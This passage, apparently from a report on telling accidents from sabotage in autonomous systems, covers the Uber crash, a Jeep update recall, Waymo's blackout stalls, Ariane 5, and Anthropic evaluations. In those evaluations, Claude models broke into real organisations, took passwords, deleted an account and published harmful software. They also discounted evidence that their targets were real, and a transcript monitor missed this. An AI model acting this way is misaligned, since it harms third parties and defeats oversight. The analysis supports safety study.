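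Two other figures in the NTSB report fit the simulation poorly. City Safety's pedestrian detection worked at speeds of up to 43 mph, but the car was travelling slightly faster than this limit 1.4 seconds before impact. To protect a pedestrian, the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. That would have left the car moving at about 15 mph, while the simulation put its speed at less than 10 mph.

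A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provides better evidence. It recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo at the same speed. A motorised dummy crossed the road pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or hit it at a significantly lower speed. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

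### How much of the crash the conflict explains

Because the two systems conflicted, the car lost a second chance to brake. The wrong labels, the lost tracking history and the one-second delay came from Uber's own software, not from this conflict. Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of that software. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers already knew what had gone wrong, but the result suggests that better prediction could have saved her even without Volvo's braking system.

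The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

Several of Uber's decisions made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017, the company reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. It had no safety division. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its training prepared operators for them. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing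 outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The official statement of probable cause does not mention Volvo's disabled braking, but a separate finding criticises Uber for switching off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities". Switching off a backup is more defensible if something equally good replaces it. Uber relied on a single human operator, and people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

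### Could someone have planted this behaviour?

From the outside, the Tempe car behaved much like the hypothetical agent whose logic bomb makes it sometimes ignore pedestrians. Its sensors detected a woman in the road, and it drove into her. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. A fault that stays hidden through so much driving could easily be mistaken for malicious code that runs only when triggered. The one-second ban on braking looks even more suspicious because someone added it deliberately.

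A planted rule to ignore pedestrians is an unlikely explanation, because the log shows that the software kept tracking Herzberg, planned a way around her, detected an emergency and finally sounded an alert. According to Uber's description of the design, each step followed from general rules that applied to every object and every emergency. The same software ran on the company's other Volvo XC90 test cars. Uber said it suppressed the brakes because it was concerned about false alarms. In the vocabulary of Avizienis and colleagues, the suppression was a deliberate but nonmalicious fault.

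Uber's simulation adds support for this explanation, because the changed software would have braked in time. But the new version contained many changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of any single rule. As with Tesla's false braking, removing malicious code could have produced the same improvement.

The NTSB did not formally rule out sabotage. The causes it excluded were the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the system, drugs and fatigue, the car's mechanical condition and the emergency response. The evidence explained most of the crash without sabotage, but much of it came from Uber. The company supplied the log, and its chief of staff and an adviser from Volvo both belonged to the investigation's vehicle automation group. Investigators found Uber's data on the car's movement consistent with data from Volvo's own modules. Those modules did not record how Uber's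 software had labelled Herzberg, so investigators could not use them to confirm that part of the log.

An investigator with only the sensor data and the car's movements would have known much less. Before the suppression ended, the car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph. The log shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the log, this would look like a weak attempt to brake for Herzberg. The same inputs and outputs would also fit a program that never detected her, one that detected her and then deleted the detection, or one with a secret instruction not to brake. Only the internal record of labels and plans distinguishes these possibilities, and an attacker who could change the software might be able to falsify that record too.

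### Combining components before and after a car is on the road

Uber and Volvo combined their systems during design, so their engineers could study both, foresee the conflict and decide what to do about it. They chose poorly, but they chose deliberately and could explain their decision to investigators. When they later decided to keep both systems on, they had time to change the radars and agree on priorities.

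The 2019 list by Cioroaica and colleagues also covers a harder case, in which a car loads new software while it is already in use and nobody has decided which component's commands take priority. Suppose that a downloaded platooning agent asks for gentle braking to keep its place in the convoy, while the car's own safety system demands an emergency stop. There are several simple rules that a brake module could follow, and each has a drawback:

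- If the latest command wins, the car may switch back and forth between gentle and hard braking.
- If the harder command wins, any false alarm from the safety system can stop the car in front of a lorry.
- If the platooning agent always wins, the car has lost its backup, just as the Volvo did.

The car's designers would have to choose a priority rule before they knew which agents it would apply to. Even with two systems they knew well, Uber and Volvo did not always give priority to the same one; it now depends on the circumstances. After a crash, investigators would also have to establish which components had been running, which they knew from the start in Tempe.

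The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that independently built controllers can conflict, but it provides no evidence about how often they do so in cars that combine them on the road.

### A Jeep update that cut the power

A closer case is the over-the-air update that the carmaker Stellantis sent to Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids on 10 October 2025, because the new software reached cars that customers were already driving. Hurd (2025) writes in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that the update was meant for the telematics system, which connects the car to the outside world. WardsAuto describes it as an update for the Uconnect infotainment system. Neither description suggests that it should have affected how the car drove.

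Cars nevertheless began to lose power, some of them on the road. Electrek reported that some had to be towed to dealers, and that several dealers did not know about the update. The manufacturer's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), gives the immediate reason. After the update, communication between the telematics module and the hybrid control processor could be incomplete, which could make the processor reset. A reset while the car was moving could cut drive power without warning.

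The recall covered 24,238 vehicles in the United States, and The Car Guide's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada. The company opened its investigation on 14 October, four days after the update. That day, the US road safety regulator called to say it had received more than 200 complaints. As of 15 October, the company knew of no accidents or injuries. It declared a safety defect the next day.

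The first repair was a change to what the filing calls the "backend policy". Hurd reported that undoing the update fixed the problem and was safe because the update had not repaired anything critical. A permanent fix was still in development when the company filed its report. The company identified the two modules that failed to communicate properly but left the form's field for the cause blank.

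A security analyst would have had good reason to suspect an attack. The telematics module is an obvious entry point for a remote attacker, and here a change to that module disabled the part that makes the car move. A compromised module could cause the same resets by deliberately sending broken messages. The company identified the affected cars from its update records, which tied the failures to the release, and the failures stopped when the update was undone. As with Tesla's release, neither fact rules out tampering before the update went out. Investigators could check for tampering by comparing the software in the cars with the version the developers had approved. A mismatch would point to tampering after approval, but even if the two matched, an insider could have planted the fault earlier.

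The filing names the carmaker as the manufacturer of the telematics software, so the Jeep case does not strictly involve third-party components. The company therefore had access to both modules and could test them together before releasing the update, which the suppliers in a platoon cannot do.

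## A changing environment: Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

The Jeeps lost power because an update had changed their software. An agent can also behave unexpectedly when its software stays the same but its surroundings change. On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road at dead traffic lights. Waymo is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The cars' task was still to take passengers across town, as it had been the day before, so the change was in their environment, not their operating context.

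### What happened on 20 December

The utility company PG&E traced the outage to a fire at one of its substations. PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power, Smart Cities Dive reported.

The robotaxis coped at first. Waymo (2026) later gave this sequence to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis:

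- From noon: Some traffic signals were already dark, an hour before PG&E's starting time. The cars crossed the junctions without notable trouble.
- About 3 pm: Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because some of its own buildings had lost power.
- About 5 pm: Cars began sending far more requests for help than usual, and remote staff took longer to answer.
- About 5:55 pm: Waymo suspended its service and set about parking the cars or bringing them in.
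- The next day: Service resumed, except where the power was still off.

People on the street saw cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger, Michele Riva, whose car stopped without warning at a crowded intersection a minute from his destination. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home.

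According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops, not cars. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to fetch it.

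### Why the cars waited

Waymo explained the mechanism three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, so each car stops and takes its turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals this way that Saturday. Occasionally, however, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker does not steer the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the worker advises the car on the safest action, and the car then usually proceeds.

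A car that asks for confirmation stays where it is until staff answer, which normally takes little time. On the evening of the blackout, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars waited at intersections.

Waymo has not fully explained why this took until 5 pm. At a city hearing in March 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco, its product director Chinmay Jain cited the scale of the blackout as it lasted into the evening and the software's caution at fully dark signals. Nightfall may also have mattered, since the sun sets in San Francisco shortly before 5 pm in late December, but Waymo does not mention it in its filing.

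### How a queue forms

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the cars send 30 requests a minute and the remote staff can answer 20. Each minute adds ten requests to the queue:

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |

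The last column is the number of cars waiting divided by 20, the number that the staff can answer in a minute.

The queue keeps growing whenever requests exceed capacity, even slightly. The staff can keep up with 19 requests a minute, and most cars wait only briefly, but at 21 a minute the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 15 a minute after the first ten minutes, the staff handle only five more a minute than arrive, so they need another 20 minutes to clear the queue.

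In a real fleet the queue cannot grow forever, because a car already waiting does not send another request. Suppose the 30 requests a minute come from 600 cars that each send one every 20 minutes. When 200 cars are waiting, the other 400 send only 20 requests a minute, which the staff can handle. The queue then stops growing, but a third of the fleet is standing still and each stopped car waits ten minutes.

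The true rates were probably lower. If the cars crossed all 7,000 dark signals between the start of the outage and the end of service, they averaged about 25 a minute, and only some crossings involved a request. Fewer requests than in the example may therefore have overwhelmed the staff. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't work out how close the company was to the limit on an ordinary day.

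### A rule that is safe for one car

It is sensible for a single car to check with a person before it crosses a confusing junction. The check delays the car by a minute, and the person may catch a mistake. This depends on someone being free to answer, which is a reasonable assumption as long as cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, hundreds of cars meet the same difficulty within the same hour, and because they run the same software, they all ask for help.

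Stopping is also the usual fail-over behaviour of a driverless car, the simple safe action it switches to when it cannot carry on normally. Other traffic can drive around one stopped car, but dozens of them at major junctions can hold up a fire engine.

Waymo gives much the same explanation. It introduced the confirmation checks early in its service, when it had fewer cars, and the checks had worked in smaller outages. By the time of this larger blackout, it had more cars. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, the cars followed their specification, but the service still failed.

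Cars in a fleet can also make the same mistake without any queue. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup for the same reason. Testing one car thoroughly enough could have exposed that error, but it would not have exposed the problem in the blackout, because a single car would have received its answer promptly.

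### Criticism from the city and from Stanford

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road after learning that some were blocking emergency vehicles. He wanted the company to be more proactive. The city's dispatchers had struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

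Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the shortage of remote staff, although the software created the demand for them.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith says he had noticed that companies across the industry lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. A poor system can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. Photographs from that Saturday showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and in such a jam the order in which staff answer requests matters. If the car at the front of a line is fiftieth in the request queue, answering the car behind it first doesn't help, because that car still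 can't move. Smith suspects that companies find this hard to manage if they treat each car as independent.

Smith also questions how the industry classifies these cars. On its standard scale, a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

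Waymo called the blackout a unique challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed, telling Axios that California loses power all the time. Cummings has the stronger argument, because although the exact date of a blackout is unpredictable, Waymo knew how many cars it had, how many staff could respond to them and what the cars did at dark signals.

### What Waymo and the regulators did next

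Waymo made two changes to address the queue. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which notifies cars there that signals may be dark. Jain said at the hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

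This removes most of the load, but some difficult crossings no longer get a human check. It also gives the fleet a new shared weakness. If someone marks the wrong region by mistake, or an intruder forges the message, every car in that region will become less cautious at the same time.

The Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo in January 2026 as part of a wider review of its rules for driverless taxis. Waymo replied that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the review needed to address. The commission does not appear to have issued a formal finding on the blackout since. The state's other regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), has acted against Waymo over a different change in the environment.

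### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks can change a road overnight, and in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes under construction.

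Waymo left the form's cause field blank, as the Jeep's maker had, but in describing the defect it gave two possible reasons. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car may detect the cones correctly and still steer between them to avoid something else. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and sent them new software in June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one.

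It did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the fault. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo paused commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

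Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company has not published a more exact cause. The June update may have addressed only one of several faults, or the November closures may have differed from the earlier ones in a way the new software did not cover.

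Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway closures, and its overall crash record is good. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so its comparison is a poor guide to safety there. Crash rates also exclude the harm done by a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it.

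### The blackout as a possible attack

The blackout had much in common with a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer service with requests until it can no longer answer real ones. Here the fleet's own cars sent the requests. An observer who knew only that hundreds of cars had stopped, that their operator was hard to reach and that fire crews could not get through might well have suspected an attack on the city. The experts Axios interviewed in the first days instead suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff.

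Each part of the evening could have had a malicious cause, but there was evidence for a harmless one:

| What people saw | How an attacker could have caused it | Evidence for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals across the city | Sabotage of the power grid | A substation fire, which PG&E's investigators put down to several factors |
| Cars stopping at many junctions | A forged command to the fleet | The cars had crossed dark signals for hours, and nearly all those that stopped later drove on by themselves |
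| Remote staff taking too long to answer | Fake requests, or a jammed mobile network | Waymo's account of a surge in requests from its own cars |
| A busy emergency hotline | A flood of fake calls | The city's dispatchers had made 31 calls themselves |

The best evidence came from outside Waymo. Anyone in San Francisco could see that the lights were out, and homes, shops and railway stations also lost power. PG&E commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the fire, and KTVU's *PG&E* reports that Exponent found a combination of factors responsible, not a single failure. These facts explain why the signals were dark, but not why cars that had handled dark signals all afternoon stopped in the evening. The public depends on Waymo's account of its own request records for that explanation.

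An investigator with access to those records could test whether the backlog caused the stops. If it did, each car should have sent a request before it stopped and moved off soon after the answer, unless other traffic was blocking it. A forged stop command would probably have halted some cars that had sent no request, perhaps in districts that still had power.

A monitor inside one car would have found little wrong, since the car was waiting for an answer as its designers intended. Detecting the problem early would have required counting requests across the whole fleet, which Waymo's new alert does. But if a saboteur had set fire to the substation to paralyse the cars, the alert would go off in the same way, and the cars' logs could be identical.

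## A changed operating context: Ariane 5 and AI agents told they were in a simulation

Waymo's cars had the same job during the blackout as before it, but the guidance system on Ariane 5, a European space rocket, used software from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 swerved off course about 37 seconds after main engine ignition, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an independent board to investigate. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the reused software, which had never failed in this way on Ariane 4.

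The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One part of the software, the alignment function, prepares the system before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north. It assumes that the rocket is still and at a known place, so its results are meaningless after lift-off.

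On Ariane 4, the function nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This meant that if a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

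### The overflow

The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number. This 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values. Half are negative and one is zero, so the largest is 32,767.

Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The values below are invented, and real ones would not grow so evenly. Suppose the horizontal bias grows by 220 a second on Ariane 4 and by 1,100 a second on Ariane 5:

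| Seconds after lift-off | Value on Ariane 4 | Value on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 22,000 |
| 29 | 6,380 | 31,900 |
| 30 | 6,600 | 33,000 (too large) |
| 40 | 8,800 (function stops) | – |

On Ariane 4, the function stops long before the value gets near the limit, but on Ariane 5 the value passes the limit just before the 30-second mark, roughly when the real failure happened.

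Nothing on Ariane 5 used the result of the calculation that overflowed, but the specification required the unit's computer to shut down after any error of this kind. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, and they protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They also aimed to keep the computer's workload to 80 per cent, and every extra check would have increased the workload. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, leaving the three variables unprotected was a deliberate but nonmalicious fault.

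### Why the backup did not help

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The standby unit failed first. The active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later, for the same reason, and began sending diagnostic data. The rocket's main computer treated these data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore it apart.

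A second unit protects well against random breakdowns. If each unit fails in one flight out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in only one flight out of a million. That calculation does not apply to a design error that both units share, because the conditions that stop one will also stop the other. The Inquiry Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. It recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

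A realistic test would have exposed the error. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference system, and nobody tested the units with that trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the trajectory of the lost flight, and it failed in the same way.

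The Ariane 5 software followed its specification and did not learn. The same inputs would have stopped it at any time since its engineers wrote it. An agent can therefore behave unexpectedly in a new context without adapting.

The higher velocity came from the new host rocket, though one could also call it a change in the environment. The board found that weather, noise and vibration did not contribute to the failure. The alignment function was also performing a task that no longer had a purpose, which is characteristic of a changed operating context.

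### Evidence against sabotage

Someone watching the Ariane 5 launch might well have suspected a tampered command. The fault resembled a logic bomb because it lay dormant through years of Ariane 4 flights and took effect only when a particular number grew too large.

The investigators had unusually good evidence for an accident. They recovered both units from around the launch site and read the details of the error from their memory, and these details matched the program code and the simulations. The investigators also knew why the conversion had no protection, and that partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided to leave it unprotected, which makes a lone saboteur unlikely.

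Even so, the reasoning was hard to find. The Inquiry Board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the volume of other documents obscured the reasoning from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this. With worse records, investigators could have explained how the rocket failed but not why someone had left that number unprotected.

### Security exercises that reached real companies

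Thirty years later, several AI agents also acted on a false assumption about where they were. Before releasing its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In one kind of test, a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret, the "flag", from another machine. The model runs without the usual safeguards against misuse so that Anthropic can measure everything it can do.

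On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these evaluations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environments, and neither company had noticed.

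A similar disclosure by OpenAI nine days earlier had prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of them against the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often a model would attack a real system if it could, because a model that found its flag in the intended place had no reason to look elsewhere.

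The first review also missed some runs. Anthropic found more exercises with open internet access in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of these exercises contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, brought the total to seven runs. It also reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

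In three of the four incidents, the model went looking elsewhere after it got stuck:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours.
- The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise going. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, it made eight attempts to exit.

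The fourth model, Claude Mythos 5, found a way to pursue its assigned target through the public internet. None of the four prompts stated which systems belonged to the exercise.

### How the models responded to signs of a real target

Claude models write out reasoning between their actions, and this text gives some indication of how they interpreted what they found. The three models in the July disclosure responded differently:

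| Model | Written reasoning about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company in all four runs, and in two argued that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that it was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | Decided after long tests that it was in a replica of the internet, then later recognised a real company | Stopped |

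Anthropic saw some grounds for optimism because only the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Its September assessment is less encouraging. Researchers restarted copies of each model from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing what the model had just read. When they replayed the moment when the research model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

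If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance (1 − 0.945^10) of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90 per cent chance within 400. But if the reasoning that led it to continue through one stretch also led it to continue through the next, it might never stop, which would be more worrying. The replays cannot show which is closer to the truth, and Anthropic does not know.

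The research model did give up in another set of replays, where the instructions allowed it to end a broken exercise without a penalty. It abandoned the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Mythos 5 worried the company most. Researchers took the responses the model had received from outside systems and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies classified 79 per cent of the responses as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise responses from real systems, but it interpreted them differently in the middle of its task.

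Stronger evidence that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Researchers added signs of this when the model was about to commit to its plan. It then acknowledged that the system might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet made it abandon the original plan in every replay. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22 per cent of them.

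Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrongly assumed that it had permission to enter the company's system. When researchers asked it at various points whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent, and an explicit ban in its instructions reduced it to zero.

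### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself acts in ways its developers do not want. On this reading, the models did what the exercise asked but had been given false information.

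The company changed its position over the next six weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, the company withdrew its earlier interpretation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what it had written.

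Anthropic also admitted a mistake in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It chose the version without these exercises, partly because its employees found that version much more usable. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises probably made the model less well aligned than later ones, although it has not found a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

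The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that all four incidents occurred in tests from the same partner, and attributes them to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. This explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why Mythos 5 discounted evidence that fresh copies of the same model interpreted correctly.

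A later case is harder to blame on a configuration error, because the testers gave the model internet access on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, and the model tried to attack a real software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes the findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

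These results fit poorly with the July reading. The same model did much the same thing in another organisation's test, without a mistaken claim about internet access to explain it, and other models in the same position mostly did not. The results also suggest that stating the facts plainly is a less reliable remedy than Anthropic's September replays implied. However, AISI did see other models carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests, so the problem is not confined to Mythos 5.

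METR's investigation could provide a more independent view of the four incidents, since Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November report on Anthropic was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

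On the present evidence, the harm required both failures. A sealed network would have kept all seven runs away from real systems, whatever the models tried to do. Even with the network open, a model would have done much less damage if it had stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real.

### What the affected organisations could see

The organisations suffered real intrusions even though the evaluator intended none. Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Fifteen outside systems installed harmful software that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database. The early version of Opus 4.6 read one person's private information.

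By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first disclosure. Neither had noticed anything, whereas an AI agent in training at Alibaba set off a firewall.

If they had noticed, they would have had good reason to call it an attack, because their records would have shown an intruder who searched for weaknesses, took passwords and copied data. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported an intrusion to the police before OpenAI said its test models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

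The company could have found one clue in its own system, where Opus 4.7 came across user accounts with "ctf", short for capture the flag, in their names. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. An investigator might have taken the names as a sign of an exercise gone wrong, but a criminal could choose the same name as a joke or a disguise. The prompt, the model's reasoning and the faulty network settings are much better evidence of an accident, but only the evaluator and its partner had them.

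Intent is also harder to assign here than in the earlier cases. Anthropic asked its models to break into a computer, whereas nobody asked Tesla's software to brake for no reason. The models broke in deliberately but chose the wrong victims. No person meant to cause harm, so Avizienis and colleagues would not call the fault malicious. The lack of human malice may offer little protection in court. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors have to investigate once a victim of such an intrusion files a criminal complaint.

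Even an observer with the full transcript can misjudge what happened. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions, it flagged about half.

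However, removing the reasoning is not a general solution. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote that it was causing real harm, and its actions alone did not raise an alarm.

### Assumptions that nobody checked again

Ariane 5 and the AI models each relied on an assumption that had been sound in an earlier setting. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias always fitted into 16 bits. In a properly sealed exercise, everything a model can reach is part of the exercise. The people responsible did not check whether these assumptions still held after the rocket and the network changed.

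Mythos 5 may also have brought such an assumption with it from training. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, and the company suggests that the models may therefore tend to conclude they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing around it was real, which was true in training. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars was designed to recognise tests and behave better during them, but these models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse.

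Unlike the AI models, the Ariane software could not check its assumption, because it contained no description of the rocket it was flying on. The models received plenty of evidence about their surroundings, and two of them reasoned about whether the internet was real. Giving an agent more information about its context will not help much if the agent discounts any evidence that would require it to stop.

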